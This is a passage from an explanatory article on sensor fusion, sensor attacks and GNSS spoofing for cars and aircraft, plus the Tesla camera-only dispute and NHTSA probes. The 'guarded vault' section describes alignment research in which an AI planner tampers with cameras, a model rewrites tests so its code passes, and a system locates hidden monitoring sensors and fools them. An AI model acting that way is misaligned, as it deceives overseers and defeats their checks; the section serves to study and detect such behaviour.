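The labels were essential. When the researchers added the same kind of weighting but trained it only on how well the whole system detected cars, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. Training it with the labels instead raised the score to 80.2, and to 82.0 when the comparison in the second step also searched neighbouring parts of the picture to allow for small errors of alignment. So giving a network adjustable weights isn't enough to make it learn when a sensor is unreliable.

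The method estimates reliability only for the camera, but snow can cover a lidar window too. The researchers leave estimates for lidar and radar to future work. *Perception Beyond the Visible* describes another system that gives less weight to unreliable camera features. It lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for an earlier system.

### A separate network for each sensor

*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes MoME, a detector that keeps the sensors partly separate. It has three "experts", one that uses only camera features, one that uses only lidar features, and one that uses both. For each place where there might be an object, a small network called a router uses the nearby camera and lidar features to select one expert. If one sensor is faulty and the router selects the expert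 that uses only the other, the faulty sensor can't disturb the result there.

Park, Kim and colleagues first trained the experts on complete data, then trained the router on examples of which a third lacked camera data and another third lacked lidar data. The table compares MoME with CMT, which was also trained with missing sensors, and with BEVFusion, which wasn't. The second column gives the score of a detector that uses only the undamaged sensor.

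| Damage | Undamaged sensor alone | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
| Lidar lost | 34.9 | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| Lidar covers only the front 120° | 34.9 | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Mud on the cameras | 56.2 | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

MoME passes Yu and colleagues' test in every row, but the single-sensor detectors it is compared with are fairly simple. BEVFormer, a stronger camera-only detector, scored 41.7 in Dong and colleagues' tests, almost as high as MoME's score without lidar. The separate experts help most when the lidar covers only part of the surroundings, because the router can then use both sensors for the area in front and the cameras elsewhere.

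These precautions help very little against mud. With muddy cameras, MoME is only 0.6 points better than CMT, and another detector, SparseFusion, scored 67.2 without any such precautions, though it scored zero when it lost lidar. The reason may be that the router was trained only with sensors that were either present or absent, and a muddy camera is in between. When the cameras were lost completely, the router sent every case to the lidar expert. With mud, it sent only 15% there and 81% to the expert that uses both sensors. In fog, it sent 99% to that expert.

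The system also needs a good router. When the researchers removed it and took the answer from whichever expert reported the highest confidence, the score on undamaged data fell from 70.3 to 33.4. The experts had been trained separately, so their confidence values weren't on the same scale. This version still ranked as the most robust by one common measure, keeping 113% of its clean score when the data was damaged, but a detector can do well on that ratio simply because its clean score is low.

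### The muddy lens, from detection to a safe stop

Possenti and colleagues point out that methods that combine sensors can mask a sensor's degradation without identifying which sensor is at fault. Mud on the camera lowered TransFusion's score by only 1.4 points, so nobody would notice the problem from its detections. But if the lidar then developed a fault, the car would have only muddy images to rely on. The car therefore needs to detect the mud even while it is driving well.

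The first evidence that a camera is partly covered comes from its own picture, such as a patch that stays still while the road moves. This check doesn't work in a traffic jam, when the whole picture is still. A network such as Park, Jeong and Yoon's can detect a covered patch in a single picture, but it may not distinguish a thin film of dirt from fog.

The other sensors can settle many of these doubts. Suppose there is a 1% chance that mud covers a certain patch of the camera's picture. The lidar and radar then both report an object in that direction, but the camera software finds nothing there. Say this disagreement happens for 90% of objects behind mud and 10% of objects in a clear picture.

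| Different objects missed in a row in the same patch | Probability of mud |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |

One miss means little, because cameras often miss objects. Several misses in the same patch of the picture, with good detections elsewhere, suggest a dirty lens. The calculation assumes the misses are otherwise independent, so they must involve different objects, not the same parked car in three successive pictures. The lidar can also help distinguish a dirty lens from fog. If the picture is hazy but the lidar still receives strong echoes from 100 metres away, the haze is probably on the lens.

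The next step is to clear the camera's view. A camera behind the windscreen can use the ordinary wipers, and an exposed one needs its own jet of washer fluid or air. Cleaning also helps show what the patch is. If it disappears and the camera detects objects there again, it was dirt. If it is still there after two or three attempts, the cause may be ice, a scratch or a crack, and more washer fluid won't help. The spray briefly covers the lens, so a car with several cameras should clean them one at a time.

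If cleaning fails, the car has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can still detect. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in time from 114 kilometres an hour if it reliably detects a pedestrian 100 metres ahead. If the remaining sensors manage only 30 metres, the limit drops to 58 kilometres an hour, or 49 on a wet road, where the car may brake at only 4 metres per second squared. The speed limit should be based on the range at which the remaining sensors detect pedestrians reliably, which can be much shorter than the range the manufacturer advertises.

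In Mobility Engineering Tech, Doria notes that radar and ultrasonic sensors can still support emergency braking at low speed when dirt or salt spray covers a camera lens. But neither can read a traffic light, so a car that has lost its only forward colour camera shouldn't enter a junction with lights, however slowly it drives. Mud on a rear camera is less urgent and may only rule out reversing.

A car can hand control to an attentive driver if it warns them early enough. The timing of such warnings is an issue in the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings. A driverless car has to stop by itself, and because stopping in a fast lane can cause a collision, it should head for a hard shoulder or a parking space. It needs working sensors to get there, which is a good reason to pull over after losing the camera rather than wait until the lidar is dirty too.

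## Deliberate deception of sensors

An attacker can choose the error in a sensor's reading, and will prefer one that looks plausible. If several sensors are within reach, the attacker will also prefer an error on which they all agree. Natural causes of error, such as mud or ice on a lens, don't adapt to the checks that engineers build against them.

Agreement between two sensors loses much of its value if an attacker can control both. Sensors that are wrong for unrelated reasons seldom report the same distance, but an attacker can make them do so every time. Test drives don't help to estimate this risk. They may show how often camera and lidar fail together in fog, but not how often somebody will try to make them fail.

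Comparing the sensors still limits what an attacker can do. In the earlier residual test with a camera and a radar, the 1% setting raises an alarm when the two distances differ by more than 5.3 metres. An attacker who shifts the camera's distance by 2 metres triggers the alarm in about 5% of checks, which is easy to overlook. But averaging the difference over a few seconds would reveal a constant 2-metre shift, and at a distance of 40 metres, an error of 2 metres does less harm than an error of 20 metres.

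### Whether an attacker must fool every sensor

Engineers often say that an attacker has to fool every modality at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state the underlying assumption that, as long as one source is untouched, some possible way of combining the sensors will always detect or prevent the attack. For this to protect a real system, the untouched sensors have to provide enough information to work out the truth, the installed software has to use them properly, and deceiving two modalities has to be much harder than deceiving one.

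The number of sensors an attacker must deceive depends on the attacker's goal and on how the system combines the sensors' reports. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor, but must deceive both to hide a real obstacle. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, deceiving one sensor is enough to hide a real obstacle, but the attacker must deceive both to make the car brake for one that isn't there. With a majority vote among three sensors, the attacker must deceive two for either purpose.

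### How many false sensors a system can withstand

Control theory gives an exact answer to the question of when the untouched sensors are sufficient. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, consider a system whose state x (for a car, perhaps its position and speed) changes by a known linear rule:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t), y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t).

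Here y holds the sensor readings, C describes what each sensor measures, and e holds the errors that the attacker adds. The error is always zero for an untouched sensor and can be any number at any moment for an attacked one. The only limit is that the attacker controls at most q sensors, and these stay the same over time.

If an attacker controls up to q sensors, the system can recover its true state whatever the attacker does if and only if the readings would still determine that state after any 2q sensors were removed.

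The factor of two arises because two different attacks can produce the same readings. Suppose only 2q sensors can distinguish state a from state b. If the system is in state a, the attacker can make q of those sensors report what they would show in state b. The readings would be the same if the system were in state b and the attacker had falsified the other q, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. If more than 2q sensors distinguish the states, at least one of the two explanations requires more than q false sensors, which exceeds the attacker's limit.

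In the simplest case, five sensors measure the same distance. The true distance is 30 metres, and an attacker makes some of the sensors report 50.

| Sensors attacked | Readings (m) | False sensors if the distance is 30 m | False sensors if it is 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30, 30, 30, 50, 50 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 30, 30, 50, 50, 50 | 3 | 2 |

With two false sensors, the three good ones outvote them. Removing any four of the five would still leave one that measures the distance, so the condition holds for q = 2. With three false sensors, the explanation that assumes fewer false sensors is wrong, and the system accepts 50 metres. It could still detect the attack, since that takes only one good sensor that disagrees with the false ones.

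The number of false sensors that a system can withstand is always less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all systems reach the highest whole number below half, which is none for two sensors, one for three or four, and two for five. But "almost all" is meant in the mathematical sense, and engineers often build systems that are exceptions. For example, a car with two position sensors and one speed sensor can't withstand even one false sensor. If an attacker shifts one of the position readings by 100 metres, the speed sensor can't show which position is right, because the car's speed doesn't depend on where it started.

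By the same reasoning, a receiver with four unknowns needs 4 + 2q satellites to withstand q false signals. It needs six satellites to withstand one false signal, as before, and eight to withstand two.

To find the true state, a computer can look for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings. This is easy with five sensors but can become impractical with hundreds, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added sensor. Fawzi and colleagues instead minimise the total size of the discrepancies, which is quick to calculate but guarantees the right answer only under a stricter condition. When all the sensors measure the same quantity, this method gives the median of their readings.

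The theorem assumes readings without noise and exact knowledge of how the system moves. Real readings are noisy, and an attacker can hide small errors in the noise. A more serious difficulty is choosing q, which should depend on how many sensors one attack can reach. Five cameras count as five sensors in the formula, but one deceptive object in front of them may mislead all five.

### Attacks on combined camera and lidar

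Software often makes poor use of the sensors that an attacker leaves alone. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked only the camera input of six detectors that combine camera and lidar. Although the lidar data were intact, and lidar usually contributes more to such detectors, the average detection score of a targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. Two of the detectors were also vulnerable to interference elsewhere in the scene, which cut their mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. The bad camera features had spread into the combined features, as can also happen when a camera is muddy, but here the attacker had chosen them to do as much damage as possible.

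Attacks on the lidar alone can work too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and cars, reports that one group used false lidar signals to compromise all eight perception programs it tested, including programs that also used a camera. Another attack changed only the timing of the data. Delaying the lidar by a single frame reduced detection accuracy by 88.5%.

One attack can deceive both a camera and a lidar, because both sensors observe the same object. Cao, Wang and colleagues designed objects that both sensors would miss, such as a traffic cone that looks slightly worn. In simulated tests on real road recordings, the objects deceived the combined camera and lidar perception of two open-source driving systems more than 90% of the time. The researchers then made physical copies. A real lidar failed to detect one of these copies in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature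 set-up both sensors missed a copy at 85% to 90% of the positions tested. In a driving simulator, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

These attackers knew exactly how the perception software worked, but Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-OBJ*, needed only the software's outputs. The researchers inserted artificial pedestrians 5 to 15 metres ahead of the car in 50 moments from road recordings, and tested a camera detector and a separate detector that combines camera and lidar.

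| Artificial pedestrian | Camera detector misses it | Combined detector misses it | Both miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Designed against the camera detector | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| Designed against the combined detector | 15% | 87% | 14% |
| Designed against both | 68% | 96% | 64% |

The second row supports combining sensors, since a pedestrian designed to fool the camera detector hardly affected the combined one. But the combined detector became the easier one to fool once the attacker took it into account. The pedestrians designed against both also worked on detectors they had not been designed for, with both detectors missing them 54% to 66% of the time. The tests were entirely simulated. The combined detector also missed a fifth of the unaltered pedestrians, so 96% somewhat overstates the attack's effect.

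An attacker can also make perception software detect an object that isn't there. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false evidence of a car or a pedestrian into recorded camera and lidar data, and the software accepted it in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). The false data came from recordings of real objects, so a detector that rejected it would probably reject real cars as well. The experiment did not test the hard part, which is producing such data in a moving car's sensors, in the right place and within the same fraction of a second.

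Adding radar makes an attack harder but not impossible. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which a single object misled camera, lidar and radar together.

Fooling a detector does not necessarily cause a crash. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced what each error would have to pass through before it changed the car's movement. An attack on one sensor matters mainly when that sensor outweighs the others in the combined result. The error usually has to last for many frames, while distance, weather and the motion of both vehicles keep changing. Newer lidars also check the timing of their pulses, and creating a false object within 5 metres of one remains difficult. The laboratory figures therefore show that these systems are vulnerable, but they are poor estimates of how often an attack on a public road would succeed.

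### What comparing the sensors recovers

Few experiments measure how much of the performance lost to an attack can be recovered by checking one type of sensor against another. In Tsai and colleagues' test with a small car, checking the camera against lidar recovered 19 of the 25 stops that an attack on the camera had prevented. This was a favourable case because the lidar was not attacked. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* also covers only attacks on one sensor at a time.

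How the car responds to a conflict between sensors matters as much as detecting it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), a paper on deceptive lidar reflections, proposes that the car trust the doubtful detection less, or slow down until later readings resolve the conflict. It also warns against discarding whatever the camera can't confirm, because cameras naturally miss some obstacles in the dark and the software would then discard a real obstacle that the lidar had found. Slowing down is safer, although it lets an attacker with access to one sensor hold up traffic.

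An attacker can also exploit areas where disagreement between sensors is normal. Cao, Jaber and colleagues found that detecting objects behind the car depends much more on the lidar than detecting objects in front. A monitor therefore has to accept more lidar-only detections behind the car, which makes a false one harder to notice.

A car can compare the positions that other vehicles send by radio with its own lidar and radar readings. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that this check works when an attacker falsifies only satellite signals, but fails if the attacker also manipulates the car's own sensors. It suggests using sensors that no single method of attack can reach, or hardware that proves nobody has altered a sensor's output. Such hardware would protect against tampering with the data, but not against a deceptive object on the road, which the sensors would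 record accurately.

### False satellite signals in aviation

Deception of sensors is already routine in satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position and the crew can see the loss. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. The International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. A separate working group estimated that spoofing had affected 41,000 flights in a single month. These counts are not recent, but *Boeing’s Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) still describes interference as a major disruptor of commercial air travel that affects routes, maintenance and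 pilots' workload.

Having many satellites in view gives little protection against spoofing. Receivers detect a bad satellite by comparing its signal with the others, but a spoofer can imitate all of them. If the false signals fit one false position, the residuals between them are close to zero. The attacker then controls every sensor, in the terms of Fawzi and colleagues' theorem.

Exposing the deception requires a source that doesn't use those signals. An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation inside the aircraft and adds them up to track its movement from a known starting point. It receives no radio signals, so a false one can't affect it directly. However, its position estimate drifts, often by around a nautical mile per hour. Two hours into a flight, it can immediately expose a false position 60 miles from the true one, but not one that moves away from the truth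 as slowly as the inertial system itself drifts.

Radio beacons on the ground don't have this problem. An aircraft sends a pulse to a beacon, times the reply and calculates the distance. If the satellite position implies that a beacon is 40 miles away and the reply implies 70, at least one of them is wrong. Distances to several beacons also give a position to replace the false one. But the beacons have to be within radio range, so they don't help in the middle of an ocean. An attacker could in principle imitate them too.

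Many aircraft use satellite-derived positions to correct drift in the inertial system, so the inertial system is no longer an independent check on those positions. Suppose a false signal places an aircraft 10 miles from its true position, and the navigation software accepts it. Each second, the software moves its combined inertial and satellite estimate 1% of the way towards the false position.

| Time since the false signal began | Error in the combined position | Remaining disagreement |
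|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 miles | 10 miles |
| 1 minute | 4.5 miles | 5.5 miles |
| 5 minutes | 9.5 miles | 0.5 miles |

After five minutes the two positions nearly match because one has become a copy of the other. The software may also have attributed the difference to faulty gyroscopes and adjusted for it. If so, the error can keep growing after the false signals stop. When the true signals return, they disagree with the combined position by 9.5 miles, and a residual test may reject them.

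The remedy for false satellite signals is to keep a second inertial calculation of the aircraft's position that never takes satellite corrections. This calculation drifts, but the false signals can't affect it. Without one, the computer can go back to a position it stored before the deception began and add the movement measured since. The crew can also navigate by beacons or ask air traffic controllers for headings, since controllers can often see the aircraft on radar.

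Comparing data from different aircraft helps to find the cause of a fault. Thomas and colleagues describe a monitor on Boeing aircraft that logs the symptoms of interference and where they occurred. Symptoms on only one aircraft may come from a faulty receiver, but if many aircraft log the same symptoms in the same region, the cause is almost certainly outside the aircraft.

### The guarded vault

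In all these cases, the attacker is outside the system. In a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, the system itself could tamper with its sensors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions may look good only because they alter the cameras.

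"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of a vault with a diamond in it. The owner wants the diamond to stay there but can judge a plan only by what the sensors will show. Suppose a search finds 100 plans after which every camera shows the diamond in place. In 10 of them the diamond is there, and in the other 90 the plan has altered the cameras or put a fake in front of them. The cameras agree in all 100 cases, so choosing among these plans by the camera pictures gives a 10% chance of keeping the diamond. Tampering makes all the cameras fail together, and the search selects for plans that do this.

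Adding another kind of sensor helps if the deceptive plans don't affect it. If a scale under the diamond exposes 80 of the 90 deceptive plans, the chance rises to 50%. But a search that takes the scale into account may find new plans that deceive the scale too. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses hiding some of the sensors. ARC objects that a capable system might notice them, or infer their locations from its owner's past behaviour, and tamper with any it finds. ARC doesn't estimate how likely this is.

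A milder form of sensor deception can occur in ordinary software. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of an AI model that is rewarded when the code it writes passes a set of tests. The model may alter the tests so that they all pass.

ARC proposes examining why the sensors agree. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes two cameras that record the colour of whatever is in front of them and a pressure plate that measures its weight. Normally all three readings match a diamond because a diamond is there. They would also match if somebody pushed diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. The AI model that predicts the readings would have to arrive at them in a different way in that case, and ARC hopes to detect the difference inside the model. This would require a precise definition of what counts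 as an explanation of the model's predictions, which ARC did not yet have when it made the proposal.

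## The dispute over driving by cameras alone

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone for automated driving. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that a second kind of sensor can make a car less safe. This is the strongest objection to sensor diversity because it comes from a company that tried radar and gave it up.

### Tesla's case against radar

On 10 April 2021, Musk asked on Twitter, "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" He said vision, because it is more precise, and concluded that Tesla should improve its cameras instead of combining sensors. In May 2021, Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America. The Model S and Model X followed in February 2022, and Tesla dropped its short-range ultrasonic sensors later that year. It also switched off the radar in older cars. In August 2025, Musk wrote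 that "lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention", meaning conflict between sensors.

Musk also argued that radar made the combined signal worse. In private messages quoted in *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe*, an article on the electric-car news site Electrek, he wrote that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduces signal/noise". Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, showed examples at a computer vision conference in June 2021. When a car ahead braked hard, the radar repeatedly lost and regained track of it. At a bridge, the radar could not measure how high the echo came from, so the combined system treated the bridge as a possible obstacle and slowed down.

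Supporters of camera-only driving also argue that cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to drive because people drive by sight, and roads, signs and signals are made for eyes. Musk wrote in October 2021 that "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets".

Another argument for using cameras alone is cost. If a radar with its wiring costs $100, fitting one to 1.8 million cars a year costs $180 million. Karpathy said in a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman that, beyond the price of the part, somebody has to buy it, calibrate it, maintain its software and deal with its faults. That work takes engineers' time away from improving the cameras. This is a serious argument, particularly for a company that sells cars to private buyers.

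According to Electrek, some Tesla engineers reportedly tried to talk Musk out of removing the radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

### Removing the radar leaves the camera's errors

Musk's question about which sensor to believe is fair, since two readings alone can't show which of them is wrong. But if the camera is wrong, removing the radar leaves the error in place and takes away the disagreement that could reveal it.

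In the earlier example with ten distance bands, the camera and the radar are each right 90% of the time. In 1,000 moments, the camera is wrong 100 times, and the radar gives a different band in 99 of those. Without the radar, the camera is still wrong 100 times, but the car has no second sensor to warn it.

The radar also contradicts the camera in 90 moments when the camera is right, so 189 moments in 1,000 need some kind of response. Disagreement is useful only if the car can respond sensibly, and a car that braked hard each time would be undriveable. This is the strongest part of Musk's objection.

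Often it does, without knowing which sensor is right. If the camera puts the car ahead at 46 metres and the radar puts it at 40, the car can keep a distance that is safe for 40. If the camera was right after all, the only loss is six metres of road. For a possible obstacle, let q be the probability that it is real, C the cost of hitting it and B the cost of slowing down for nothing. Slowing down is worthwhile when

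q > B/(B + C).

If a collision is a thousand times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down whenever the probability of a collision is above about one in a thousand. A radar detection can therefore justify slowing down even when it is probably false.

This reasoning works less well for steering. If one sensor places the lane to the left and another places it to the right, neither is the cautious choice, and there may be a barrier halfway between them. The car then needs more evidence, such as its recent path or a third sensor, or it has to slow down while it can still follow the lane.

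### When a second sensor does harm

In theory, an extra measurement can't make the best possible estimate worse, because a system can always give it no weight. Real systems don't always choose the right weights, however. Suppose the camera's distance errors have a standard deviation of σ_c, the radar's have σ_r, and the errors are independent and average zero. If the radar gets a weight w and the camera gets 1 − w, the combined estimate is better than the camera alone only when

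w < 2σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_r²).

The right-hand side is twice the ideal weight. For example, if the camera's standard deviation is 1 metre and the radar's is 3 metres, the ideal radar weight is 10%, which gives a combined standard deviation of 0.95 metres, 5% lower than with the camera alone. At 20% the radar brings no benefit, and at 50% the standard deviation is 1.58 metres, 58% higher than with the camera alone. Dropping the radar looks reasonable in this case, because the wrong weights can add much more error than the right ones remove.

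Radars usually measure distance better than this, and Karpathy's examples involved lost and false objects rather than errors in distance. False alarms matter most when the car acts on them. Suppose a car meets one stopped vehicle in its lane in 100,000 kilometres. The radar detects it but also raises 100 false alarms at bridges and signs. The camera never raises these false alarms, but it sometimes misses a real vehicle. The table shows how often an alarm is real when only the radar reports an obstacle.

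| View | Stopped vehicles the camera misses | Chance that a radar-only alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Glare | 50% | 1 in 200 |

With the threshold of one in a thousand, the car should ignore the radar alarm when the camera's view is clear and slow down when there is glare. Braking at every alarm therefore makes the car drive worse, as Tesla found, but the radar is valuable when the camera can't see. To use the radar well, the car must be able to detect when that happens.

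In Park, Jeong and Yoon's tests with covered lenses, the camera spoiled the signal, which suggests that the problem comes from how systems combine sensors and isn't unique to radar.

Musk has conceded much of this. In the messages that Electrek quotes, he wrote that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that high-resolution radars were already available and are now common. The signal-to-noise argument is therefore a judgement about the radars Tesla could buy in 2021, and it doesn't show that cameras do better alone than with any other sensor. Musk's broader claim of 2025, that lidar and radar reduce safety, is hard to reconcile with the messages.

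Tesla wanted to eliminate conflicts between radar and cameras, but it also used them to collect training data. In the 2021 talk, Karpathy listed 221 triggers that made Tesla's cars save video for training the camera networks, including a mismatch between radar and vision. Comparing the two was apparently a good way to find the cameras' mistakes, even though radar was a poor guide for braking.

### Driving by sight

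Human drivers prove that vision can be enough to drive a car in good conditions, but not that any particular camera and computer can match them. A driver's eyes cope with a wide range of brightness, and the driver can turn, lean and look from under a sun visor. Tesla's forward cameras sit together behind the windscreen, where the same low sun can blind them all.

People also usually notice when they can't see. A driver with the sun in their eyes squints and slows down, though not always enough, and fog and glare cause many crashes among human drivers. A camera network has to learn separately to detect when its view is obscured. If it is trained only to report objects, it can mistake a patch of glare with no visible objects for an empty road.

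A camera-only car can detect when its cameras aren't seeing properly. People notice this with eyes alone, and software can check the image. But it is hard to find out how well such a check works, because when it fails, the road appears clear, the image is rated as good, and nothing else on the car contradicts either result. Another type of sensor can catch some of these failures and provide training examples, as lidar and radar did for Park, Jeong and Yoon's network.

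Tesla is trying to improve the pictures themselves. The company said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare, according to the document that closed the preliminary phase of an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The idea is to give the network the sensor's raw values, which keep detail that ordinary image processing discards. This could well help with glare, but it can't recover light that fog has scattered on the way to the lens.

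### The designs of Waymo and Mobileye

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes the opposite approach and combines all three types of sensor. The version of its system presented in August 2024 has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars with overlapping fields of view. The previous version had 29 cameras and five lidars, so Waymo has also cut costs, but by using fewer sensors while keeping all three types. A taxi that earns fares all day can also recover the cost of sensors that would be hard to justify in a family car.

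Waymo's combined design can use weak evidence from several sensors at once, but it also risks sudden, severe failure. It is hard for outsiders to judge how well Waymo's software avoids this, because the public benchmarks test other detectors.

Mobileye, whose founders proposed the validation argument from independent subsystems, keeps cameras in one channel and radar and lidar in another. Weast described this design for Intel, then Mobileye's parent company. In January 2020, Mobileye showed a car driving through Jerusalem with cameras alone, so it agrees with Tesla that a car can do a lot with cameras alone, but it also wants a second system that doesn't depend on them.

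Musk's question has fairly simple answers when the channels are separate. The car can brake when either channel detects an obstacle, though this causes more false alarms. Some decisions, such as where the lane runs, have no cautious option, and for these Mobileye described another rule in 2024. A primary system proposes a path, a second system checks whether the path is acceptable, and a fallback takes over if it isn't. A failure in any one of the three should not lead to a bad decision. The weakness of separate channels is that they overlap only partly, so the camera channel has no real backup at a traffic light.

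### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system detects when the car's cameras can't see. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to supervise. On 17 October 2024, the agency opened a preliminary inquiry into four crashes. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars. Electrek describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

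NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The conditions included glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that FSD did not detect that common road conditions had impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

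A late alert does little to help the driver. At 110 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres to stop. The alert must therefore come at least 3.7 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle, and earlier if the driver was not watching the road closely.

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as the failure of the "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. This is narrower than much of the public debate suggests, since the agency does not allege that a car without radar is defective. Tesla could in principle satisfy the agency with better software for the existing cameras.

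But NHTSA does connect the problem to the removal of radar. Tesla developed its degradation detection when it began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal November 2023 crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it is looking at six more recent incidents.

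On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One of them, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system, and asks for the messages, test records and data behind it. Electrek believes the document almost certainly shows radar catching situations that cameras miss. This is a guess from the title, as the Electrek writer more or less admits, and the document is not public.

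NHTSA's other requests may be more informative. It asks how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, which made the warning easier to miss.

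Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) shows that on 6 August the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". By early December 2026, no answer to that question had appeared in public, nor had any recall or decision to close the case. The answer may never appear in full. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of an earlier response, so that response has no public version.

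### The inquiry into unexpected braking

A camera-only car can also brake for things that aren't there. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 16 February 2022 after 354 complaints about 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2022). By 4 May there were 758 complaints, according to NHTSA's letter to Tesla (2022).

The inquiry covered early 2021 cars, which had radar, and cars built from about the end of April 2021, which did not. Its published totals don't separate the two. The complaints came in during the months after Tesla began delivering cars without radar, so many people suspected the cameras. But Tesla was also changing its software and selling more cars, and news reports about sudden braking encourage owners to complain.

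The agency closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 and announced this on 2 July, the date of its letter about "Radar Saves Us". By then the inquiry covered 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports, most of them from Tesla. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists no crashes. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited Tesla's software updates in early 2022 and a fall in reports to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency also said the braking had not moved cars out of their lanes or reduced the gap to the car behind enough to cause a collision.

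The steep fall in reports of false braking counts in Tesla's favour, because it happened without any new sensor in a fleet that had largely or entirely stopped using radar. But the inquiry also included cars built without radar, so removing it did not by itself end false braking.

The fall in complaints doesn't show whether the cars now miss more obstacles or fewer. The easiest way to stop a car braking for shadows is to require more evidence before it brakes, but that may also make it brake later for a real obstacle in fog. NHTSA asks about this trade-off in the visibility investigation, requesting the numbers of correct, false and missed detections for each update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility.

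### Why crash rates don't settle the dispute

The difference between the crash rates of Tesla's cars and Waymo's can't simply be credited to the sensors, because the two fleets differ in almost everything else, including software, maps, roads, speeds, weather and the rules for counting a crash. The most important difference is the driver. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, but a supervised Tesla has a person who can prevent a crash after the cameras have failed, so its crash rate measures the car and the driver together.

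The mix of roads alone can reverse the result. In this invented example, the fleet with cameras only has 25% more crashes on each kind of road:

| | Cameras only | Cameras, radar and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| City crashes per million km | 5 | 4 |
| Motorway crashes per million km | 1.25 | 1 |
| Share of driving in the city | 20% | 90% |
| All crashes per million km | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Overall, the camera-only fleet appears to be almost twice as safe, simply because it does most of its driving on motorways.

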